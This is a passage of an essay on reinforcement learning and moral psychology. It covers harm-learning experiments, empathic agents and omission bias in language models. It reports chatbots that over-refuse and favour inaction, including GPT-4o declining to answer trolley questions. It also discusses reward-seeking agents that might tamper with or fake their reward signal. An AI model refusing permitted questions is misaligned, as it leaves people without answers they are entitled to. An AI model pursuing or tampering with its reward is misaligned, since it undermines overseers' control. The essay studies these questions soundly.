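A Decider might choose between £5 with 2 shocks and £8 with 5 shocks. The second option adds £3 and three shocks, so a person who only trades money against pain takes it if avoiding one shock is worth less than £1 to them. By varying the amounts, researchers can estimate the price each person puts on a shock, which is a harm weight. The model that best described people's choices had separate weights for their own pain and for the Receiver's. Most people gave up more money to spare the Receiver, a stranger, than to spare themselves.

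The experiment shows that people can weigh harm against profit much as a reward function does. It is weak evidence about how they learned to do so, because they were shown the amounts and had nothing to learn. It does have an advantage over trolley problems, since the stakes were real. *What we say and what we do* argues that personal gain competes more strongly with the rule against harming others when the money and pain are real, although people expect the opposite.

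### Learning to avoid harming someone else

To find out how people learn which choices hurt someone, researchers need a task in which model-free and model-based learners behave differently. Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, used a two-step task. Participants first chose between two pictures, each of which led to one coloured zone about 70% of the time and to another about 30%. In the zone they chose between two more pictures, and the result was either a moderately painful shock or no shock. The shocks went to the participant in some blocks and to a stranger in others.

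Trials with the rarer result distinguish model-free from model-based learners. Suppose a participant chooses the picture that usually leads to the blue zone but ends up in the yellow zone, where the stranger gets a shock. A model-free learner switches to the other picture next time because the last choice ended badly, whereas a model-based learner chooses the same picture again because it is still the best way to avoid the yellow zone.

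Lockwood and colleagues analysed 9,792 choices by 36 people. The participants used both model-based and model-free learning, whether the shocks were for themselves or the stranger. In a fitted model, model-based learning had a weight of 0.55 when the shocks were for the participant and 0.45 when they were for the stranger. The weights differed mainly because people were more likely to change their choice after hurting the stranger than after hurting themselves, whether or not that choice had led to the usual zone.

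The difference is small, and the link to moral judgment is mixed. People who more firmly rejected harming an innocent person to help several others also tended to be more model-free when learning for the stranger (a correlation of 0.37), as Cushman and Crockett would predict. But the participants also judged 23 harmful actions that varied in how much suffering they caused and how unpleasant they would be to perform. Those who relied more on model-free learning for the stranger tended to judge by the suffering. Cushman's account links model-free values to the unpleasantness of the action, but Lockwood and colleagues found no significant relation between model-free learning for the stranger and judging by unpleasantness.

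A possible reason is that "model-free" covers two different things. In this task, it means reacting to pain that the last choice just caused, while in the trolley problem it means following a value formed years earlier, regardless of present results. A person could easily do a lot of one and little of the other.

It is also uncertain whether the participants' learning was model-free at all. Someone who wrongly suspected that the pictures now led to different zones would switch after a rare result, and would be using a model to do so. Lockwood and colleagues acknowledge that a different model can produce apparently model-free choices, and that people were so sensitive to the stranger's pain that their learning may have been slightly more complex than the strict definition allows. The same problem affects every study that infers an algorithm from choices. A good fit shows that the brain could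 be running that algorithm, but others may fit equally well. *An assessment of the temporal dynamics of moral decisions* similarly criticises research on dilemmas because knowing which option people chose reveals little about how they chose it.

People might also think less hard when deciding for a stranger. Huang, Du and Zhen (2026), in *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality*, found signs of this when 92 adults earned rewards for themselves or for a future participant. Model-based planning earned more points in this task, but participants used it less for the other person, and earned that person an average of 624 points, compared with 662 for themselves. Unlike Lockwood's participants, they also showed less model-free learning for the other person. The gap in planning was smaller among people who generally give more weight to others'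 interests.

Lockwood and colleagues argue that low effort doesn't explain their result. Participants took equally long to choose for both people, and the difference appeared only after pain. The two studies also differ in whether participants were preventing harm or earning rewards, which may matter. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based and model-free pain avoidance learning*, note that the evidence for two separate systems has been much less clear for avoiding punishment than for gaining rewards.

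### How outcomes shift people between rules and calculation

People may learn about ways of making decisions as well as about particular actions. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, tested this in four experiments with 2,328 participants in total. Each participant faced 13 realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one option and cost–benefit reasoning, which compares the good and bad results for everyone affected, favoured the other. After each choice, participants read what had happened. For half the participants, following the rule always turned out well and following cost–benefit reasoning always turned out badly, while for the other half it was the reverse.

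In the first experiment, the share of people who chose the option favored by cost–benefit reasoning rose from 52% in the first dilemma to 68% in the last when that reasoning worked, and fell from 56% to 44% when following rules worked. The dilemmas involved different actions, and the rule sometimes required acting and sometimes required not acting, so participants couldn't do well just by repeating an action.

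Some of the learning carried over to other decisions. In the second experiment, participants divided £200 between a charity that supports deliberately infecting volunteers to speed up vaccine research and one that supports conventional medical research. Those who had seen cost–benefit reasoning succeed gave the first charity £97.70 on average, and the others gave it £86.73. In the third experiment, the effect on donations was clear only among participants who seemed to have learned about strategies rather than particular actions, not across all participants. In the fourth experiment, the effect appeared among such learners in a separate study about two hours later. Participants believed other researchers were running that study, so it is unlikely that they were only trying to please the experimenters.

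These results support the idea that moral decisions respond to reward and punishment, but they make it harder to equate following rules with model-free learning. Model-based learning models best described most participants, including those who saw rules succeed. A person can evidently follow a rule because they predict that breaking it will turn out badly. Maier and colleagues also used people's feelings about pretend harmful acts as a sign of model-free learning, and the training had no significant effect on those feelings. However, thirteen dilemmas may be too few to change feelings that formed over a whole childhood.

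In *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues put a moral dilemma into the two-step task. Participants imagined steering a runaway wagon full of pathogens. They could send it towards a reservoir, where it might make about 100 people ill and kill about two of them, or onto a closed track, where it might kill a colleague. In 30% of cases, a computer error sent the wagon the other way. Choosing the reservoir followed rules such as "do not kill", while cost–benefit reasoning favoured the closed track.

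The final sample was 130 people who made 125 choices each. When the wagon had gone where they sent it, they repeated their choice 90% of the time after a good outcome and 87% of the time after a bad one. When the computer had sent it the other way, they repeated their choice 89% of the time after either outcome. In those cases, a purely model-free learner would have been more likely to repeat the choice after a good outcome than after a bad one, and a purely model-based learner less likely. These effects could cancel out in someone who used both kinds of learning, and in the fitted model, model-based learning had an average weight of 45%.

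Tahmasebi and colleagues concede that some participants may have learned only which key to press. Moral feedback can produce quick but fairly shallow learning. *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* reports that people learned arbitrary moral rules, invented for the experiment, within 30 rounds of feedback.

### Haas's moral gridworlds

If people learn moral values by reinforcement, researchers should be able to study the process by building agents that learn in the same way. The philosopher Julia Haas proposed this in *Moral Gridworlds* in 2020. She suggests using RL principles to study human moral cognition, then using the findings to design artificial agents. *Passing the Moral Turing Test* describes one such gridworld, in which an agent learns to trade monetary profit against fair dealing, as people do in behavioural economics experiments. A machine would pass the proposed moral Turing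 test if its moral responses couldn't be told apart from a person's.

Suppose an agent in such a world has learned to value a fair deal at 4 points in addition to the money. It deals fairly when cheating would earn 3 points more, but cheats when cheating would earn 5 more. The proposal implies that people's choices should follow the same pattern. People would weigh fairness and profit on the same scale, and experience could change how much profit they would give up for fairness. An agent or person raised where others punish cheating should then value fairness more than one raised where cheating is profitable.

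Building the agent has the advantage of forcing researchers to state the theory exactly. Awad and colleagues complain that many theories of moral judgment exist only in words and predict only that people will choose one thing more often in one situation than in another. An agent makes a particular choice when it has to give up a particular amount, and researchers can compare that choice with what people do. In *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), including Haas, use this to test motivation. They reason that morally motivated behaviour should persist as the agent has to give up more for it, so they measure how sensitive the agent is to the size of the sacrifice. They suggest testing people in the same way.

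Haas also concludes that evidence that the mind works by assigning values would reopen the question of whether artificial agents can have moral cognition, according to *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help in designing moral AI*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on one of her seminars. For now, an agent that matched people's choices would show that learned values are enough to produce such choices, but not that people arrive at them in the same way.

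### Other explanations of the difference

Pushing someone differs from flipping a switch in several ways, and past punishment is only one possible reason people judge the two acts differently. Intention is another. In the push case, the bystander uses a person's body to stop the trolley, so the death is a means to saving the five. In the switch case, the five would be saved even if the side track were empty, so the death is a side effect. Many philosophers hold that intending a death is worse than merely foreseeing one.

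Experiments support this as a partial explanation. People object more to the trapdoor than to the side track, although the physical action is the same and only the role of the death differs. They also object more to pushing a man than to dropping him through the trapdoor, although his death is a means in both cases and only the physical contact differs. *Moral judgment reloaded*, which tested a matched set of dilemmas, found that people's judgments depended on intention, physical force, whether the victim would have died anyway, and whether the person deciding was among those saved.

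John Mikhail's theory of universal moral grammar explains such patterns with rules. It holds that people, without noticing, break an action down into causes, intentions and effects, much as they parse a sentence, and apply unconscious principles to the result. This would explain how people can judge unfamiliar cases. Crockett objects that the theory describes how people represent a dilemma but not how the brain assigns values to what it represents or combines those values into a judgment.

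The two approaches could be combined by attaching the stored value to "using force on someone as a means" instead of to "pushing". But the grammar would then provide much of the explanation, because learning theory takes the categories as given. An RL agent can learn different values for two situations only if its state distinguishes them, and trial and error does not by itself explain why people sort harms by intention.

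Another explanation is that people sometimes judge an action by asking what would happen if everybody acted that way, or whether everyone affected could agree to the rule behind it. Railway workers might agree to a rule of diverting trolleys towards fewer people, since each worker is more likely to be in the larger group. They might agree to a rule of pushing someone off a footbridge to stop a trolley for the same reason, so agreement alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. Defenders of this explanation could add that people on a footbridge, unlike people on the tracks, have not accepted the risk of being hit by a trolley.

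Researchers could test the learning account more directly by training people with mild penalties to avoid a blue lever, telling them the penalties have ended, and then presenting the switch case with either a blue or a red lever. If stored values affect moral judgment, people should be more reluctant to divert the trolley with the blue lever. The rival explanations predict no such effect, because the lever's colour does not change anyone's intentions, the cause of death, or what the workers could agree to.

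## Where the comparison with human moral psychology fails

Learning theory may explain why people and trained agents avoid some of the same actions. But an agent can share one feature of human moral psychology without having the others, so a designer who borrows from psychology needs to know which features the agent shares.

### Reward and feeling

In a deep RL agent, a negative reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the network's parameters, not a kind of pain. If the robot's network estimates the value of crossing the bridge at 5 and a fall gives a reward of −90, the program adjusts the parameters using an error of −90 − 5 = −95.

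The minus sign on a reward means little by itself. Suppose an engineer adds 100 points to every delivery. A fall now earns 10 instead of −90, a safe crossing earns 110 and waiting earns 106. Crossing is worth 105 on average, so the robot still waits, and a fall still produces an error of 10 − 105 = −95. The robots with and without the extra points learn the same behaviour, so it would be odd to conclude from the sign of the reward that a fall is unpleasant for one and mildly pleasant for the other.

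Like the reward, the error that a deep RL agent learns from is a poor match for pain. Many deep RL programs store experiences and learn from them later. The program in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) keeps the last 500,000 steps and draws 32 of them at random for each update, so it uses a single collision about 32 times on average. If every use hurt, the agent would suffer one accident dozens of times, often long after it happened. Engineers can also stop the updates when training ends, and the robot still avoids pushing people even though it no longer has errors to learn from.

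A penalty makes an agent's action less likely, much as a scolding does for a child. But people also react at the moment of acting, as suggested by a study in which participants' blood vessels narrowed when they performed pretend harm. A lower number in an agent's network is not evidence that the agent feels anything. It also doesn't prove that no artificial system could feel, because that would require a theory of what feeling depends on.

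### Empathy by swapping places

People often judge that something is bad for others because they know it is bad for themselves. Bussmann and colleagues built a rough version of this into an agent by training two networks. The first learns ordinary action values from the agent's own reward. To train the second, the program takes the state that follows each action, swaps the agent with the nearest other creature, and uses the first network to estimate what the agent could expect in that position. The second network chooses the actions, and it learns to predict

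β × (r + γ × best value in its own place) + (1 − β) × γ × best value in the other's place

where β (beta) is a selfishness weight. At β = 1 this is ordinary Q-learning, and at β = 0 only the other's position counts.

In the first experiment, a robot and a cat move around a grid. The robot earns 1 point for every step it stays in working order, up to 500 steps. When the two collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other. The run ends if the robot is harmed, while a harmed cat leaves the grid. The robot loses no points for harming the cat, and it gains by getting rid of the cat because the cat is the only danger on the grid.

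Suppose hitting the cat is worth 300 to the robot and avoiding it is worth 280. The cat's position is worth 0 if the robot hits it and 280 if it doesn't. Ignoring discounting, hitting the cat scores 300β and avoiding it scores 280, so the robot hits the cat only if its selfishness weight, β, is above 0.93. In the experiment, robots with lower selfishness weights harmed the cat less often. They learned more slowly but eventually found ways to survive without harming it.

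The second experiment has nine batteries, a robot, and a simulated human who moves at random. The first battery each of them collects is worth 1 point, the second is worth 0.9, and so on. A robot that took all nine would get 5.4 points, while a split of five and four would give them 7.4 points in total. The robot took fewer batteries as β fell. The division was most equal at β = 0.5, and at 0.25 the robot got less than the human.

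Putting itself in another creature's place misleads a robot when that creature has different needs. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may earn reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, which would be bad for a cat. At the bridge, a waterproof robot that has never lost points in the river would see no harm in knocking someone in. If rain damaged its electronics, it might try to rescue pedestrians from the rain. Bussmann and colleagues mention the option of projecting only negative rewards onto others. This would stop the robot from pushing cats towards sockets, but a robot that can't drown would still have no negative reward for drowning to project.

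People make similar mistakes, such as giving a present they would want themselves, but they can ask the other person or notice that the person is unhappy. Bussmann and colleagues suggest letting the other agent signal when something has gone badly for it. In their experiments, hand-written code built the swapped states and always had the cat's position, even when the robot couldn't see the cat.

Estimating how someone fares is also different from caring about it. With β = 1.2, the cat's position would have a negative weight, and the same two networks would steer the robot towards making the cat worse off. The method copies the part of empathy that uses one's own experience to guess at someone else's, but the concern comes from a weight that the designer chose.

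### Guilt and the option that lost

Suppose the robot crosses at once to save a drowning swimmer and knocks the person on the bridge against the railing, breaking their wrist. Crossing may have been right, but most people would still think somebody owes the injured person an apology and help with the medical bills. Philosophers use the term moral residue for what is still owed or regrettable after a justified choice. People often respond to it with guilt, which *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) describes as remorse with a desire to make amends.

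A summed reward does not record this. If the rescue adds 100 points and the broken wrist subtracts 30, the total is 70. A less urgent rescue that adds 70 points and hurts nobody has the same total, so the total gives the robot no reason to go back to the bridge afterwards.

RL researchers use "regret" to mean the reward an agent missed by not following the best policy. A robot that correctly chose the lesser harm has no regret in this sense, while a person in the same position can feel terrible and still believe they would have to do it again.

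A utilitarian may be right that the robot's lack of remorse is an advantage, because remorse over a right choice only adds to the suffering. But the injured person's claim to help doesn't depend on how the rescuer feels, and a designer can build in a response to it. The state needs a variable that records the injury, just as it needs one for a promise, and the reward has to favour calling an ambulance and reporting the accident until someone has dealt with the injury. The robot would then make amends without remorse. An apology would have to come from the company, which can also pay compensation.

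### Learning from few cases

People can change their moral choices after far fewer examples than most RL agents need. Participants in experiments by Maier and colleagues shifted between rules and cost–benefit reasoning over 13 dilemmas, while Rosen and colleagues trained most of their MoralityGym agents for a million steps. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the participants were adults with decades of experience and the agents had to learn even how to move around the grid.

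Language accounts for part of the difference. A child who hears "never push anyone near water" can apply the rule to bridges, docks and swimming pools without learning by trial and error in each place. The child can also ask why, and work out that a friend in a dinghy who wants a push is an exception. Other people know the rule too, so the child sees them follow it, hears them blame those who break it, and can appeal to it when someone else pushes a person near water.

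The model-free account of harm aversion may describe how a scolding changes a child's reactions, but it leaves out most of what the child learns from the explanation that comes with it. A delivery robot trained only by reward can't use such an explanation. An engineer has to turn it into a penalty or a constraint and train the robot again.

### Language models and the bias towards inaction

Language models learn from human writing before anyone trains them on rewards, so one might expect their moral judgments to be closer to people's. A useful test is omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1990 study by Ritov and Baron, who found that people became more reluctant to vaccinate when a vaccine's risk was ambiguous.

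The ordinary trolley problem can't distinguish a bias toward inaction from an objection to killing, because saving the five always requires an action. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* therefore adds dilemmas in which doing nothing leads to the better overall outcome.

An RL agent whose reward depends only on outcomes has no inherent omission bias, because it evaluates waiting like any other action. It acquires the bias if its designer measures harm against a baseline of doing nothing. Language models seem to acquire it even when their designers haven't chosen such a baseline.

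In the first study of *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), 285 people from a representative US sample and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 22 problems. Thirteen set cost–benefit reasoning against a moral rule, and nine set self-interest against the common good, for example by asking whether to save water in a drought. The models were more altruistic than people on the self-interest problems. They also showed a stronger omission bias on the moral-rule problems, where they usually endorsed inaction.

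Two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, varied the wording and added everyday dilemmas adapted from an online forum. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, in questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required none. The models' omission bias on these questions was therefore not an amplified human bias, because people showed none.

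The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. A model might answer "no" when asked whether to leave a meeting to help a roommate, and again when asked whether to stay. 404 Media reports an average gap of 4.6 percentage points between the two wordings for people and gaps of 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models.

In their last study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the two biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the chatbot version showed both biases. The version without fine-tuning did not, and neither did Centaur, which had been further trained on data from psychology experiments. Human text alone therefore doesn't seem to produce the biases, and training a model to be a good chatbot probably does. A rater who sees one answer at a time may approve of cautious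 advice in each case, and would notice the contradiction only by comparing answers to both versions of a question. This evidence comes from one family of models, and because chatbot training has several stages, it doesn't show that the reward stage was responsible.

Human moral judgment also varies between communities. *Small-scale utilitarianism* found that members of a Mayangna and Miskito community in Nicaragua probably had no omission bias when they judged trolley problems. A designer who wants an agent to match human judgment therefore has to specify which group of people it should match.

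### Later tests of language models

Lee and colleagues tested eight models on 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering in the road. In the first version, a friend will kill it only if the driver says so. In the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver objects. If a model answers both times that the driver should not speak up, the deer is left suffering in the first version and killed in the second, so the model seems to favor inaction regardless of the outcome. The table gives percentages of the pairs.

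| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 29.8 | 4.6 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 49.1 | 5.0 | 45.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 11.0 | 4.6 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 27.4 | 8.4 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 16.5 | 1.4 | 82.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0 | 2.3 | 52.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3 | 22.7 | 71.0 |

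The larger model was more consistent in each of the three families. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least omission bias but often made the opposite mistake, intervening in both versions.

These figures overstate how common the bias is. Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which a language model gave conflicting answers when prompted to argue from five moral theories. On average, the models answered "no" to both about 30% of the time on those scenarios and 17% of the time on a random sample from the full pool. Inaction is always the "no" answer in this test, so the test can't separate omission bias from the tendency to say no that Cheung and colleagues found. No people took part, so it also can't show whether the models are more biased than people.

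Lee and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias through prompts. Asking a model to reason first, or to state a moral principle before answering, lowered the average rate. Asking it to give a tentative answer and then argue against it raised the rate, perhaps because the model then defended its first "no". The two helpful prompts also led models to answer "yes" to both more often, so part of the improvement came from replacing one inconsistency with another.

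Some apparent inaction is a refusal to answer. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) asked GPT-4o whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem. Asked "Should I pull the lever?", it answered yes 14% of the time and refused or gave no clear answer 69% of the time. Nine days earlier, the same version of the model had answered yes to the same question 30% of the time. When Himmelreich asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, it answered yes 99% of the time.

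GPT-4o never endorsed pushing a man off a footbridge, under any wording, so it reproduces the contrast between the switch and the push that most people show. Cushman's explanation of this contrast depends on experiences such as being scolded for pushing another child. GPT-4o has had no such experiences, so the explanation can't apply to it directly. Its training data included a great deal about trolley problems, and it may have picked up the usual verdicts there. Other models were less consistent. GPT-4o-mini almost always answered no when asked whether it should push, but called pushing permissible 92% of the time. The reasoning model o3-mini, which works through a problem before answering, endorsed pushing in 71% of replies when the prompt described the scene in full, and in 2% when the prompt only mentioned the dilemma by name.

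Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that language models' answers could change when they renamed "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about the models' moral judgments don't stand. That may go too far for results that hold across several wordings, but a match with human answers on one wording is poor evidence that a model judges the way humans do.

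### How people judge a machine's choice

People might judge an AI agent differently from a person even if it made the same choices. For *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) told 195 students about a railway worker or an AI program that either diverted a trolley or let it run on. On a scale of 0 to 100, the students gave the AI an average blame rating of 44 and the worker 32, and whether the trolley was diverted made no significant difference. In a second experiment, 194 students read about a choice whether to push someone off a footbridge. They gave higher blame ratings for pushing (53) than for holding back (38), and whether the agent was a human or an AI made no difference.

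Earlier studies disagree with these results and with each other. As Zhang and colleagues recount, Malle, Voiklis and their colleagues found that people thought it more permissible for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person to save four. Participants blamed humans considerably more for acting than for refraining, but blamed robots almost as much for refraining as for acting. Komatsu and colleagues found no such difference when they asked how wrong the choices were. Bigman and Gray found that people didn't want machines to make life-and-death decisions at all.

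Part of the conflict disappears when the questions are separated. Someone can believe that a machine shouldn't make the decision and also that, if it does, it should save the larger number. Dong and colleagues found both attitudes in two experiments with 523 people, who preferred to leave driving dilemmas to a human but generally favoured the utilitarian choice. Judgments of blame and permissibility can also differ. In the first experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the students blamed the AI more than the worker but rated their conduct about equally permissible.

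The descriptions also differ. "Robot", "artificial intelligence program" and "driverless car" may suggest machines with quite different abilities, and Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that people blame a machine less when it seems more human. The effects are also small and fragile. When Zhang and colleagues gave 236 students both dilemmas, the overall difference in blame between the AI and the worker disappeared, though the students still rated the AI's conduct in the trolley case as less permissible than the worker's (50 against 59).

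*Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people and language models are both biased towards blaming driverless cars. An engineer who uses a language model to judge a robot's conduct should therefore check whether the model would judge a person the same way for the same conduct.

### What a designer can use

The parallel with human learning is most useful for predicting how habits go wrong. Engineers can test a robot for outdated habits the way psychologists test rats, by changing what an outcome is worth and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Imagining oneself in another's place can give a first estimate of physical harm to creatures with similar weaknesses, as long as the designer checks it against what those creatures need.

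Words such as "pain", "empathy" and "regret" are misleading when they lead readers to expect the rest of the human response from a robot. A person who refuses to push someone will often also hesitate in similar cases, and will often feel bad and try to help if they do injure someone. A designer can't assume any of this about a robot that has only learned not to push.

Human biases are sometimes worth keeping. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that people's mental shortcuts often work well, and that someone has to choose which ones a model should keep. A robot that waits because its sensors can't tell a swimmer from a drowning person may be showing good judgment. Its designers could test this by reversing the default, so that the robot is already crossing and has to brake to wait. If it keeps going when the risks and benefits are unchanged,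 its earlier caution was only a preference for leaving things as they were.

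## Whether an agent that maximises reward can act for ethical reasons

The danger to the person on the bridge is a reason for the robot to wait. Philosophers call such a fact a normative reason, because it counts for or against an action whether or not anyone notices it. A rotten plank is a normative reason not to cross, even for a walker who doesn't know it is rotten. A motivating reason is the consideration that someone acts on. If the walker turns back because it looks like rain, the plank is still a normative reason for turning back, but the walker's motivating reason is the expected rain.

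Someone who asks whether the robot waits for ethical reasons may therefore be asking whether any moral reason bears on what it does, whether it acts for reasons at all, or whether it could act for a moral reason.

Most writers on machine ethics accept that moral reasons bear on what robots do. Knoks and Slavkovik start from Floridi and Sanders's definition of a moral agent as anything whose actions can cause moral good or evil. The definition covers very simple machines, and Knoks and Slavkovik treat it as a useful stipulation because such machines can hurt people. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes this undemanding sense of "artificial moral agent" from a substantial one, in which the agent would have rights and responsibilities.

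In his 2026 dissertation *Decision-makers without Reasons*, Graff denies that present AI systems have moral reasons even in the normative sense. He argues that they don't share our "form of life", Ludwig Wittgenstein's term for the common activities and reactions that give words and rules their meaning. A designer can accept this and still build a careful robot. A rolling boulder has no reason to stop, but people have a reason to stop it, and likewise the company has a reason to make its robot wait. If Graff is right, though, the robot can't act for a moral reason, because it has none.

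### Which agents act for reasons

Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that RL agents have goals, at least in a minimal sense. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that a system acts when it has learned to respond to an internal state that indicates something about its surroundings. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition, but so does an image classifier that learns to output "panda" for pictures of pandas, and a classifier doesn't seem to pursue anything.

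Butlin therefore adds that an agent must be capable of instrumental behaviour, which means doing one thing because of what it makes possible later. The classifier cannot do this because its answer has no effect on which picture comes next. In Q-learning, a reward at the end of a sequence raises the values of the steps that led to it. A robot can therefore learn to drive to the bridge because it can deliver the parcel on the other side, even though reaching the bridge earns no reward.

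Whether something counts as an agent may also depend on how an observer describes it. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference. For example, if a server in an office computes a robot's movements, whether the robot counts as an agent could depend on whether the server is considered part of it.

Having goals in this sense is not yet acting for reasons. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, reserves that description for agents that use a model of their environment to search ahead. With some help from the summary by Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the argument runs as follows:

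- An RL agent has goals.
- Given those goals, facts about what an action would lead to count for or against the action.
- A model-based agent represents such facts, because its model contains the chance of each next state after each action.
- It uses them, together with the values of those states, to choose what to do.
- An agent that chooses on the basis of facts that favour its action acts for a reason.

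After the company introduced the penalty for falls, the model-based robot waited because it predicted that the person might end up in the water. The model-free robot waited only because an actual fall had lowered its stored value for crossing, and nothing in its comparison of stored values represented a person or a river. It resembles someone who avoids a street because they were once robbed there but has forgotten the robbery, so that the robbery explains their behaviour without being their reason for it.

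Other writers also treat models as central to agency. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) says that philosophy, psychology, neuroscience and AI all treat model-based deliberation as a hallmark of genuine agency. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model the consequences of one's actions as the essential property of an agent, which would mean that the model-free robot is not an agent at all.

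The last step of the argument is the most open to doubt. Dung accepts that model-based agents choose actions by their expected results but doesn't think this is enough for acting for reasons. When a person reaches for a cup, their motor system predicts where the hand will go. Those predictions guide the movement, but they aren't the person's reasons, because the person can neither reflect on them nor experience them. Dung thinks an agent's reasons must belong to the agent as a whole.

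Dung suggests that two abilities would together be sufficient for an agent to act for reasons. The agent must have beliefs, meaning states it can combine with different goals and revise in response to new evidence. It must also be able to consider its reasons as reasons and endorse or reject them. A robot that can use its estimate of a fall only to plan deliveries would fail the first condition. It would come closer if it could use the same estimate to warn a cyclist or plan a rescue. Dung thinks some current or near-future model-based systems might have beliefs in this sense.

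The second condition is much harder for a machine to meet, but it may not be necessary. A toddler who runs to a parent because a dog is barking seems to have a reason for running, though toddlers don't usually assess their reasons. Dung leaves open whether an agent can own its reasons in a less sophisticated way.

Graff takes a stricter view. He argues that neither of the main philosophical accounts of motivating reasons allows us to attribute such reasons to AI systems, so it is misleading to explain a system's output by "its reasons", as some researchers have proposed. In the bridge example, an engineer who reads that the robot waited because someone was in danger may expect it to wait for a person clinging to the outside of the railing, even though it has only learned to wait for people standing on the bridge.

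I think Butlin's argument succeeds for a modest sense of "reason", in which an agent's choice depends on a represented fact that favours that choice. But the argument is harder to apply to deep RL than the contrast between the two robots suggests, because a network trained without a model of its environment may still have learned to make some predictions internally. We therefore can't tell from the training method alone whether the agent looks ahead.

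### Whether reward is the goal

If the robot does act for a reason, that reason may be that waiting earns more reward. The person's safety would then matter to the robot only as a way of getting more reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion, examines alignment researcher Alex Turner's claim that training an agent with reward does not make reward its goal.

On Turner's account, reward can change an agent that doesn't represent the reward at all. If the robot earns a reward for braking for someone, the training program strengthens whatever in the network produced the braking, such as the detection of a person and the link from that detection to the brakes. Turner counts an agent as pursuing reward only if it would reliably choose reward when it couldn't both get the reward and complete the task. A robot that had learned to get parcels across without hitting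 anyone would have no motive to tamper with its score, even if it knew how.

By comparison, natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but few people aim to have as many as possible. Turner also rejects an argument from the mathematics of RL. Some algorithms have been proven to eventually find the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. A real robot can't do that, because some of those actions would destroy it.

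One objection in the online discussion is that meta-learning makes the thesis fail even for the model-free methods Turner mainly had in mind. Training can produce a network that keeps learning within each task. If such a network receives its reward as an input, and the best action changes from one task to the next, it may learn to try different actions and repeat the ones that score well. It would then pursue reward even after engineers stopped changing its weights.

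*Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that reward-seeking is plausible because reward is a simple goal and pursuing it requires no unnecessary reasoning about means. An agent that wants reward doesn't have to work out, in each new task, that scoring well would serve some other purpose. However, Redwood Research uses "motivation" only as a tool for predicting what an agent will do, and doesn't claim that anything inside the agent corresponds to it. An agent could therefore be a reward-seeker in this sense without having a motivating reason in the philosophers' sense.

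Model-based agents seem to be a harder case for Turner, because they calculate expected reward before they act. This makes his view hard to combine with Butlin's, since the agents with the best claim to act for reasons are also the most likely to act for the sake of reward. But a robot can calculate expected reward either by predicting where people will be and applying a rule such as "a person in the water counts as −100", or by predicting the number that its camera system will report. If a lorry blocks the camera, the first robot still waits and the second crosses. Only the second treats the reward signal as its goal. The first tries to avoid the fall itself, and uses the number to measure how much a fall counts.

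de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, draws a similar distinction for people and animals. He argues that reward signals are evidence about what is valuable, much as signals from the retina are evidence about how far away something is. The brain uses retinal signals to estimate distance, but the estimate is about the object and not about the retina. In the same way, sweetness is evidence that a doughnut is worth eating, and someone who then reads that it contains 600 calories may want it less without taking a bite.

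In the mathematical version, a hidden parameter fixes how valuable each result is, and the agent updates its beliefs about that parameter after each signal. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman used the same structure in Cake or Death, where the hidden parameter was the correct moral standard. Such an agent has no reason to fake its own reward, because that would only produce misleading evidence. It can still go wrong if the signals are systematically misleading, for example if they track sweetness when healthy eating is what matters. De Font-Reaulx proposes this as an account of natural agents, and an ordinary delivery robot would work this way only if engineers designed it to.

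### The honest shopkeeper

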